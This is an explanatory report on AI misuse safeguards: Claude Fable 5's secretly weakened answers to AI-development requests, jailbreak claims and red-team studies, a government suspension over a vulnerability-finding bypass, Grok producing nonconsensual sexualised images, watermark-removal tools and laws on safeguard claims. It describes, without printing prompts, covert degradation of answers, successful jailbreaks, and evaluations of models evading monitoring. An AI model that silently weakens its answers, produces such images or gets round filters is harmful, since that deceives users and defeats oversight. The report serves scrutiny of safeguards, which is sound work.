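Fable 5 had another safeguard, for requests about building frontier language models, and Anthropic designed it so that users wouldn't notice it. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the description of this safeguard in the system card, the document in which Anthropic reports its safety tests. If someone asked for help with, say, the infrastructure for training a large model, Fable 5 would give a weaker answer without telling the user, rather than fall back to another model. The system could do this, for example, by modifying the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings.

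Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its reason was that recent models can speed up their own development, and it wanted to avoid helping the companies most willing to break its ban on using Claude to build competitors. Secrecy has a practical advantage because a determined user who sees a block knows to rephrase the request, but might not realise this after getting a slightly worse answer.

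AI researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic and open-source developers who don't. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and wrote that it strengthened the argument that AI safety was a cover for monopoly. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "anti-science".

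Anthropic reversed the policy by the next day and said it would make the limits visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize," a spokesperson told Goldman, adding that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

The invisible version would have been almost impossible for outsiders to evaluate. When a fallback notice appears on a harmless request, users can report it and researchers can count it. But a deliberately weakened answer looks like an ordinary bad one, so neither users nor independent testers could have told how often the filter made a mistake. Tests of Fable 5's skill at AI research would have been unreliable for the same reason.

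Anthropic disclosed the limits in a single paragraph of a 319-page document. A customer who hadn't read that paragraph would have had no reason to doubt an answer.

### Did anyone get past the filters?

Soon after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. The news agency Europa Press treated the claim as established in its headline, *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026), or "Claude Fable 5's security breached in less than 48 hours".

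SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. The company argued that Pliny had only persuaded the model to continue after it had declined, which is possible with nearly all language models. The classifiers that guard against the worst risks run separately, so persuading the model doesn't switch them off. Anthropic also said that Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the answers and that the others contained only general information from public sources.

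Part of this dispute is about what counts as a "jailbreak". Many people would use the word for any trick that gets a model to say what it had just refused to say. Anthropic counted only cases that beat its classifiers and gave meaningful help with something very dangerous. By the broader definition, Pliny may well have succeeded, at least on topics the launch post doesn't list among those its new classifiers covered, such as psychological manipulation.

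Anthropic said a wider review of recent use had found no successful bypass that produced truly dangerous content. Outsiders can't settle whether that is correct, because only the company has the usage records and Pliny's screenshots don't show which model wrote each answer.

Other testers found some weaknesses but also a clear improvement over older models. Andre Hall of 0DIN, a security company with a commercial interest in jailbreaks, reported that 11 previously known techniques worked against Fable 5 on its first day. 0DIN had counted 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7 (Hall 2026, *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*). The suspension cut the testing short, so 11 is a minimum even for known techniques.

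*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from an Italian research institute, tested four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Three other AI models judged by majority vote whether each apparent success was real. Both Claude models resisted most attacks. Fixed ways of disguising a request hardly ever worked, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted after each failure. Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern in other defences, but their attacks succeeded much more often.

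None of these results disproves the launch claim, since none involved a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's sense. They do contradict a simpler reading of it, that nobody could jailbreak Fable 5.

### Who took Fable 5 offline, and why?

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order, based on export control powers, to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

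In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls. Export controls were an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because an American criminal could have used the bypass just as well. The order even covered Mythos 5, which its users could already access without most of its cybersecurity filters.

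According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company wrote that evening that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Hall blamed the suspension on "a single viral jailbreak", a description that fits Pliny's posts. Anthropic later said the government had instead acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

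This account comes from a company with an interest in making the bypass look minor. The government was much vaguer in public. When it lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", GovConWire reports.

### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it named, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic described the behaviour as routine defensive work that fell within the safety margin.

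If those tests were sound, the bypass probably did little to increase the risk of cyberattacks, but that doesn't show whether the filter worked as intended. After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block. The list puts finding vulnerabilities that other models can find under low-risk uses, many of which the company would prefer to allow, and developing exploits under high-risk uses, which it wants to block.

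The demonstration code therefore looks more like a miss by the filter than the vulnerability reports do, even if it was harmless here. Anthropic could reply that a simple demonstration isn't a working weapon. Anthropic published the list only after the dispute, so nobody could have used it in June to decide whether the filter had failed.

Anthropic also objected that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard were applied to everyone. This is plausible because UK AISI had found a way past every system it tested. But the government had to decide quickly about a model whose unfiltered version Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public. A temporary restriction while experts examined the report is easier to justify than a permanent one. The stronger objection is to the process, since the letter didn't specify what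 Anthropic needed to fix.

Some people seem to have expected a complete fix. Willison quoted a news report from during the suspension, which said that one way to end it was to make sure nobody could jailbreak Anthropic's models, though it acknowledged that this might be impossible. The report also quoted a source who suggested that a change of attitude might be enough, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

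### What changed when it came back

The government allowed Mythos 5 to return to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 four days later. By then, Fable 5 had been unavailable for nearly three weeks. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but acknowledged that it would also interrupt more harmless coding and debugging.

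It is unclear how much the new classifier improved safety. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, a weaker model that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. A person who triggers the classifier could therefore get much the same answer, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block it. The change makes more sense as a response to the government's concern, or as a precaution in case the technique also worked for more dangerous requests.

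According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This outside support is useful and implies that the filters were already strong when the government restricted the model. But Anthropic gave no figures from these tests, so readers can't tell how much the new classifier improved on the old one.

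Anthropic also started a programme for researchers to submit possible jailbreaks and promised government testers earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

### The biology filter

Fable 5's biology filter was too broad at launch. It blocked almost all biology questions, including those about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic reasoned that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and that refining the filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

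The filter did what Anthropic had designed it to do, so few of these blocks were false positives by the company's standard, but they were plainly errors for a patient who wanted to understand a blood test.

On 7 August Anthropic announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to add detailed exceptions for harmless uses, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5 could then answer far more questions about health and schoolwork and give more help to doctors. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, by then the newer Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained of little use to professional biologists. Anthropic planned to serve them through separate access for approved users.

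The 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't show whether the new classifier misses more dangerous requests. Anthropic could have achieved the same drop by raising the threshold and letting more of them through. The company said it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful research and on dual-use research, which can help or harm people. It did not publish how often either version missed harmful requests.

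The word "generally" is compatible with either a small or a large drop in the share of dangerous requests the filter catches. Suppose the old filter caught 99 of every 100. If the new one catches 98, the update is an excellent trade for most users. If it catches 80, twenty times as many dangerous requests get through.

Details about what a biology filter misses could help an attacker, which is a reason to withhold some of this information. A single overall detection rate would reveal much less, and Anthropic published one for the technique in Amazon's report.

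Anthropic wrote that the updated safeguards in the next version, Fable 5.1, caused fewer false positives than Fable 5's did "at launch", a low standard given how much Fable 5 blocked at first. The updated safeguards still triggered more often than Opus 5's.

The claim about jailbreaks also changed. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak", a term that matches the top level of a severity scale it had proposed in July. This isn't directly comparable with "no universal jailbreak", because severity on that scale also depends on how much a jailbreak helps an attacker and how easy it is to find and use. A very broad jailbreak could therefore still rank below "critical".

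### The pause in November

Anthropic released Fable 5 with very broad filters that it planned to refine later. In November, it instead paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, as Amodei (2026) disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei wrote that the filters were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models need, in a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

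The essay also announced a delay of at least six weeks to the company's next model, which attracted most of the attention. The release pause is more relevant here because Amodei tied it to the quality of a safeguard. Developers rarely say publicly that their filters aren't good enough for a product they want to sell.

This is consistent with what Anthropic said about Fable 5 in the summer. A filter that misses one dangerous request in 1,000 might be acceptable when the model behind it can do only a little more than other tools, but not when the model can do much more. As models improve, filters have to improve too to keep the risk the same.

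However, the quoted passage doesn't define the standard. It gives no target for missed misuse or false positives, so outsiders can't judge how far short the filters fell or, when releases resume, whether Anthropic has met its standard. The company evidently considered the existing filters good enough for Fable 5 and its successors, since those models stayed on sale.

Amodei described such delays as costly, but investors didn't seem worried. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Nolan also noted that the company faced growing criticism from AI safety advocates, once its closest allies, which gave it another reason to demonstrate caution. Neither the rise in shares nor the criticism shows that the pause was insincere.

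### Grok's limits on editing photos of real people

Anthropic built its filters before it released Fable 5, while xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added important limits to its chatbot Grok only after a scandal. Around the start of 2026, users of X, xAI's social network, asked Grok to undress people in photographs or put them in bikinis. Grok often did so and posted the results publicly. The targets were mostly women who hadn't consented, and some were children.

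X first restricted image editing through Grok's public account to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced technical measures to stop that account from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said it would block Grok from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

Reuters tested the new limits almost immediately. Nine of its reporters gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, often telling it that the person hadn't consented or would be humiliated. The agency published the results in February 2026, in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images*:

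| Test period | Prompts | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

The drop between the two periods is small enough to be due to chance, and Reuters couldn't tell whether xAI had changed anything. The reporters wrote their own prompts, so the percentages don't show how often Grok complied with ordinary users. But they are high enough to show that Grok had no effective filter for this kind of request.

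xAI could say that the announcement was accurate, at least in part. Reuters found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing such pictures in the same quantity. The reporters got their images from the chatbot, where only the person asking sees the result, and the promise about editing photographs referred to the public account. But someone who read that X had stopped Grok from undressing real people would reasonably have assumed that the chatbot would refuse too. To the person in the photograph, it makes little difference which version of Grok made the picture, because the user can save it and post it anywhere.

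A better filter was technically possible, since ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama all declined when Reuters gave them the same or similar prompts. xAI also had an easier task than Anthropic in one respect. Defenders and attackers both ask for help finding flaws in computer programs, and a filter often can't distinguish between them, but few people have a legitimate reason to ask for a sexualised picture of someone they say has refused.

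## What does the law require of claims about safeguards?

In the United States, companies generally don't have to advertise how well a safeguard works, but they need evidence for any advertising claims they make. The EU and California go further by requiring developers to mark AI-generated content. None of these rules directly addresses a company that weakens or withdraws a safeguard, though some would limit what it could do or require it to publish an explanation.

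### The US rule on advertising claims

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. In a policy statement on advertising, the FTC (1984) explained that an objective claim about a product implies that the advertiser has a "reasonable basis" for it. A company that lacks this basis breaks the law when it runs the advertisement, even if the claim later turns out to be true.

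How much evidence a company needs depends on the claim. An advertiser that says "tests prove" something must have at least those tests. In other cases, the FTC weighs factors including the consequences of a false claim, the cost of gathering evidence and how much evidence experts consider reasonable. A detector sold for catching cheats should need stronger evidence than one sold for polishing marketing copy, because a false flag can seriously harm a student.

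The rule also covers what an advertisement implies, if the interpretation is reasonable. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, for example, it reported that a bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. If the FTC treated the launch post as advertising, Anthropic would need records of that testing. It would need much more evidence if customers could reasonably take the post to mean that nobody could jailbreak the model, but that reading is hard to defend because Anthropic also warned that universal jailbreaks were probably unavoidable.

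A company can't use tests done after it makes a claim as a substitute for the ones it should have had beforehand. But the FTC may decide not to bring a case if later tests show that the claim was true, or it may issue a narrower order.

### What Workado has to do

Workado had advertised its detector as 98% accurate based on other people's tests on academic writing. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 21 August 2025, applies the general rule to every product Workado sells for detecting AI-made or AI-altered content. The company may make a claim about how well such a product works only if the claim isn't misleading and "competent and reliable evidence" supports it. Such evidence means tests or other research that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate.

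Workado must have this evidence each time it makes the claim, and the evidence must be recent enough to support it. If a new AI model made the detector outdated, as happened to some of the detectors that Nakajima and Mizuno tested, Workado couldn't keep repeating its old figure.

The company also has to keep detailed records of the tests behind any claim, including:

- the test data, where they came from and how many texts belonged to each category;
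- the steps it took to keep training data out of the test;
- its reasons for thinking that the test data suit the product's expected uses;
- its statistical results, including preliminary ones.

For five years after Workado last makes a claim, it must also keep any tests or complaints that cast doubt on that claim. Under these rules, the company would have had to explain in writing why research abstracts were a suitable test for a tool it promoted for marketing copy. But it has to show the records only to the FTC, so customers and outside researchers can't check them.

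Workado had 180 days, until mid-February 2026, to email its existing subscribers about the settlement. The FTC wrote the email, which says that the company claimed 98% accuracy and that, according to the FTC, it had no proof. The email ends with the hope that customers will "use the tool as a guide to further improve your writing". It doesn't mention the 53% accuracy figure from the FTC's complaint, so customers wouldn't learn from it how well the detector worked.

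The settlement did not require Workado to pay anything, according to *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Each future violation could cost the company up to $53,088. The order lasts 20 years and requires annual compliance reports for the first four.

### The public statement that disappeared

The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a provision that would have required Workado to post a description of its evidence on its product pages within a day of making a claim. The final order has no such provision, although one sentence still refers to a provision titled "Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence".

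The leftover reference suggests that the FTC cut the provision from an earlier draft. It probably did so before the public could comment, because the provision is already missing from an April 2025 copy of the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025).

Two organisations asked for stronger terms. EPIC (2025), a privacy research centre in Washington, wanted the FTC to make Workado submit its detector to independent testing. It argued that ordinary consumers can't test a company's claims and that the case showed why companies shouldn't verify their own products. The Center for AI and Digital Policy also asked for independent testing, and wanted Workado to publish the detector's effectiveness on its website and tell customers they could cancel.

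The FTC declined all these requests. It replied that the order already prohibited unsupported claims, which was the conduct at issue, and that a company's evidence could include independent tests. The order is a reasonable remedy for one company's false advertising, but Workado's customers still have to trust evidence they can't see.

### Which test counts?

The order names no test set, minimum sample size or acceptable error rate. Crowell & Moring noted in May 2025 that the standards of evidence for claims about AI performance were still developing. The order relies on methods that the profession "generally" accepts, which works best in a field where experts agree on how to run a test. Researchers who test detectors often disagree about how to do so, including whether to count AI-polished text as AI-written.

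Even on one kind of text, a detector's accuracy depends on how much of the test set was written by humans. If the model behind Workado's detector caught 53% of AI text and wrongly flagged about 4% of human text, it would be 74.5% accurate on a test set that was half human text and about 92% accurate on one that was 90% human text. A vendor could truthfully report either figure. The higher figure would probably mislead a customer who wanted to know how much AI text the tool catches, but the order doesn't specify which measure a company must use.

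Vendors could train their detectors to do well on a fixed official test, and new AI models would soon make the test outdated. Requiring a company to justify its choice of test data avoids both problems, but someone still has to judge whether the justification is good.

### The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

In the summer of 2026 the FTC began investigating much larger AI companies. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. An agency spokesperson confirmed that the demands concerned potential consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

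*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports, citing an unnamed source, that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC could use these documents to compare what the companies told customers about their safeguards with their own records, as it did with Workado's advertising.

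On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but the FTC did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in the design of its models. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

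No complaint or settlement appears to have followed by early December 2026. The FTC uses these demands to gather evidence before deciding whether to sue, so they are not a finding that either company broke the law. If the agency closes the investigation without a case, the public may never learn much about that evidence. The FTC said in its 1984 statement that it expected to reveal few investigations of advertising evidence before they ended, because it thought the public had little to contribute.

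On the day the FTC sent its first demands, a group of state attorneys general also sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about the safety of its chatbot. The previous week, a federal task force that the FTC's chairman co-chairs had announced that AI companies must immediately report and fix incidents, Curi reported. A rule about incidents might not cover a filter that testers found weak but that had not yet led to harm.

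### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 applies regardless of what a company advertises. Since 2 August 2026, it has required providers of AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. AI that only helps with standard editing is exempt. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

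The marking must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible" (quoted in Edwards, 2026, *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*). Providers may take into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

Article 50 sets no numerical threshold for any of these terms. OpenAI's text watermark, for example, is usually undetectable after moderate editing. Whether that counts as "robust" depends on what other companies could achieve at a reasonable cost. To decide, a regulator would need comparable results for several watermarks, and Anthropic hasn't published such results for Claude.

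In June 2026, the European Commission published more detailed guidance, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content. Edwards, a law professor, describes the code as advisory but expects it to carry weight in any enforcement case. Under Measure 3.3, companies that sign the code choose which malicious behaviour to defend against, based on plausible threats to each type of content. The code encourages them to update their assessment of these threats often and to make repeated attacks harder by limiting how quickly users can send requests.

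Regular updates are better than testing against one old list of attacks. But the passage Edwards quotes sets no minimum detection rate and lets developers choose the attacks. The developers of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also chosen the attacks they tested against.

OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) endorses the code but asks for enough flexibility to reflect the limits of current techniques.

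InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* reports that programmers were sharing software for removing the new watermarks within hours of their introduction. Edwards concluded that such software probably didn't put Anthropic in breach of Article 50, because the law requires only what is feasible. An outside test that defeats a watermark is therefore not enough to show that its provider broke the law. Article 50 also doesn't apply to the people who make the removal software.

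### Where the wording and the technology don't match

Most other legislation on the subject is no more precise. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) analysed 43 bills and laws from the United States and the EU, dated January 2022 to January 2025. Seven became law, including the AI Act.

Ten of the 43 documents mention robustness, all in general terms, and none mentions any other technical property of a mark, so they set no limit on false positives. Six require marks to be as robust as is technically feasible, a standard that changes with the technology. It is also unclear which mark would be the most robust, since one watermark might survive cropping but not compression and another might do the reverse. Robustness can also conflict with quality, since a visible mark would be hardest to remove if it covered the whole picture.

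Some requirements are impossible to meet if read literally. A bill might require a watermark on everything a model produces, but a response of a single vowel is too short to contain one.

Only two of the 14 documents that require some form of hidden mark discuss how to detect it. Fábrega and colleagues point out that the other 12, read literally, could allow a mark that nobody can detect. Article 50 requires AI content to be detectable, but providers can restrict access to the detector, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for text.

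Seven bills would ban people from removing marks. This could hinder independent testing, because researchers have to try to remove a watermark to find out how robust it is. Only one, from Ohio, limits the ban to people who want to conceal that AI made the content.

One good argument for keeping numbers out of legislation is that a detection rate that was ambitious in 2024 could be trivial by 2027, and a legislature can't easily revise it every year. Fábrega and colleagues suggest that laws could instead name the properties that matter and leave the details to standards bodies. That would make compliance measurable without writing one method into law.

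### California's two laws

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, took effect on the same day as Article 50. It requires large AI providers to put a hidden mark in the content their systems generate. As far as is technically feasible, the mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". Providers must also offer the public a free tool for detecting the mark, on a website and through an interface that other software can use, but the law sets no maximum error rate for the tool. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty.

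Fábrega and colleagues say the companies that provide the AI must also provide the tool, and the statute supports that reading. Edwards instead assigns the duty to large platforms from 2027. The statute also limits the duty to images, video and audio, which may help explain why OpenAI lets anyone check an image but restricts its text detector. Large platforms have a separate duty from 2027 not to strip the marks from content they host, as far as is feasible.

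SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, is more relevant to filters such as Fable 5's. It prohibits developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

The FTC's rule has no such exception for good faith. Suppose a developer honestly believes that its filter stops nearly all requests for help with biological weapons, but has tested it only against a short list of known attacks. Advertising that belief as fact could violate the FTC's rule because the evidence was inadequate. Under SB 53, the developer could argue that its mistake was reasonable. That argument should get weaker as more studies show how poorly such tests predict the results of adaptive attacks.

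SB 53 also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk. If they make a material change to it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

### Would a company have to tell the public?

The table applies each rule to a company that weakens or withdraws a safeguard.

| Rule | If the safeguard gets weaker | If the company withdraws it |
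|---|---|---|
| FTC advertising rule | The company must stop making claims it can't support | No duty to announce it |
| Workado order | The same, for Workado's detectors only | No duty to announce it; the required email covers only the settlement |
| Article 50 | The company may be in breach if a more robust mark is feasible | Ceasing to mark AI content would be a breach |
| SB 942 | The same for the hidden mark; no accuracy standard for the detection tool | Ceasing to offer the mark or the tool would be a breach |
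| SB 53 | The company must publish its new framework and reasons if the change to the framework is material | The same |

A company usually satisfies the advertising rule by no longer making a claim, even if people who read the claim never learn that it was withdrawn. The rule would not have changed how OpenAI withdrew its text classifier in 2023. OpenAI had published the tool's poor scores at launch, so it had no inflated accuracy claim to correct and could take the tool offline without an announcement. Apple could likewise remove all mention of its photo scanning from its website without explaining why.

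Article 50 and SB 942 would make some newer safeguards harder to withdraw. If OpenAI shut down its public image checker without a replacement, it would probably violate SB 942. Nikon announced its suspension although the AI provisions in these laws didn't require it to. Neither law would have helped Nikon's customers, because those provisions don't cover a signature that a camera puts on an ordinary photograph.

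SB 53 comes closest to requiring public notice, but it might not cover a change to a single filter. Anthropic could have raised the threshold of Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026 without altering its published framework. The company announced the update, but none of these rules clearly required it to publish how many dangerous requests the new version missed.

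## What should developers publish about a safeguard, and when?

Developers rarely have a legal duty to publish how well a safeguard works, so customers and researchers depend mostly on what companies choose to reveal. People need a safeguard's test results before they rely on it and reports of its failures once it is in use. If the developer withdraws it, they also need to know which past decisions to reconsider.

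### At launch

UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* gives developers a five-step plan. The developer first states what the safeguards have to achieve, then describes them, collects evidence that they are good enough, and plans how to keep checking them after launch. Finally, it explains why the evidence and the plan are sufficient. Stating the requirement first matters because a developer that runs its tests first can pick a standard its results already meet.

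The institute's follow-up, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, works through an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An imaginary developer has testers measure how much effort it takes to get past its safeguards, then estimates how much misuse that difficulty would prevent. The developer would use a result such as "no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours" as one input when estimating the remaining risk.

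Sellers of detectors and watermarks need to publish much the same things. Both error rates should come with the number of cases behind them, because a small test can't support a strong claim. Suppose a detector wrongly flags none of *n* human texts. The highest false positive rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this result satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a detector flags none of 300 human-written texts as AI-written, that result supports a claim that its false positive rate is under 1%. A claim of under 0.1% needs about 3,000 texts with no false positives. If the detector wrongly flags one text, the 1% claim needs about 475.

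The developer should set the threshold before the test and use the one customers get by default. It should also explain where the test texts came from, how old they are, which AI models the test covered and whose writing is missing. Workado already has to keep most of this information for the FTC, so a company under a similar order could publish it with little extra work.

The developer of a filter should describe the attacker it had in mind, including what the attacker knew about the filter and whether they could see its scores. The attacker's success rates after 1, 10 and 100 tries are much more useful than a single percentage. The list of known failures should include unfixed ones, described in general terms.

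### Grading a jailbreak

In July 2026, soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading the jailbreaks that people find after launch. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale covers only cybersecurity and runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). The grade depends on four scores:

| Axis | What it measures | How the scoring works |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | 4 for expert-level output with severe consequences if misused; a 0 ends the scoring at CJS-0 |
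| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | 0 if it works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | Higher if the model does more of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Full score if it is public; 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

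Anthropic adds the scores together, and each level of the total is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding makes sense if each point on an axis multiplies the risk. For example, if each point doubled the risk, a jailbreak that scored one point higher on each of two axes would be four times as serious. But Anthropic calls the scale only "logarithmic in spirit", and the points don't correspond to measured quantities.

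The total sets a minimum grade, which Anthropic can raise if, for instance, a fix is unlikely soon. Among the company's examples, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many hacking tasks gets CJS-4 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*), while help with a harmless database attack copied from common tutorials gets CJS-0.

A shared scale could have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic and the US government had no agreed way to describe how serious the reported bypass of Fable 5 was. But the scale measures how dangerous a jailbreak is, not how well the filter works. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before then would have received a high grade, but it would get CJS-0 today because every scanner can detect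 Log4Shell. A developer's record could therefore improve only because other companies' tools had improved, so developers should also report how often their filters fail.

The developer grades its own failures and has a reason to grade them leniently, since a low grade can spare it bad publicity and perhaps a government order. The rule against lowering the total doesn't help much if the developer also chooses the four scores. Capability gain is especially open to dispute because it depends on which other tools the developer uses for comparison, and Anthropic made that comparison itself in the Fable 5 dispute. A technique is less dangerous when few people know it, so the discoverability score also gives the developer a reason to keep it quiet.

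If the developer published the four scores separately, with their date and the tools used for comparison, others could challenge them. The person who found the jailbreak, or an outside organisation, could also score it before seeing the developer's grade. Anthropic has asked academics, civil society and governments to comment on the draft.

### When a filter isn't running

A safeguard can fail without a jailbreak if it isn't running. Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million chats with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Testing the filters' accuracy wouldn't have revealed this. If a filter catches 99% of the dangerous requests it checks but checks only 90% of traffic, it catches about 89% overall, assuming dangerous requests are equally common in the unchecked traffic.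 Developers should therefore report what share of traffic their filters check and any long gaps in coverage.

Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same problem, but it withheld one incident. The Next Web notes that Claude, which had read the unredacted account, judged the incident important and thought Anthropic could publish it in some form.

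### Letting outsiders in

Some evidence about safeguards is confidential, and for a long time developers decided how much of it outsiders could report. In 2025 OpenAI told the nonprofit Future of Life Institute (2025) that it included outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed evaluators in the company and give them access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

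Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun work. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. Two of these organisations have published detailed terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an investigation into whether models secretly work against their developers, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of the company's own tests for problems such as deception. The details of METR's redaction terms at Anthropic come from a Ukrainian news report, Sizov's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026).

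| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Scope | Models, safety practices and risk management | Whether models subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
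| What the company can remove | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Right to publish | No veto; METR can say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Two reports; Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | One report, with nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |

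METR has the strongest terms of the three. OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because if an unreleased model evaded its monitoring, the public couldn't learn that from Transluce's report. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them but doesn't have to publish them.

Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Transluce will likewise report which requests for more access OpenAI turned down.

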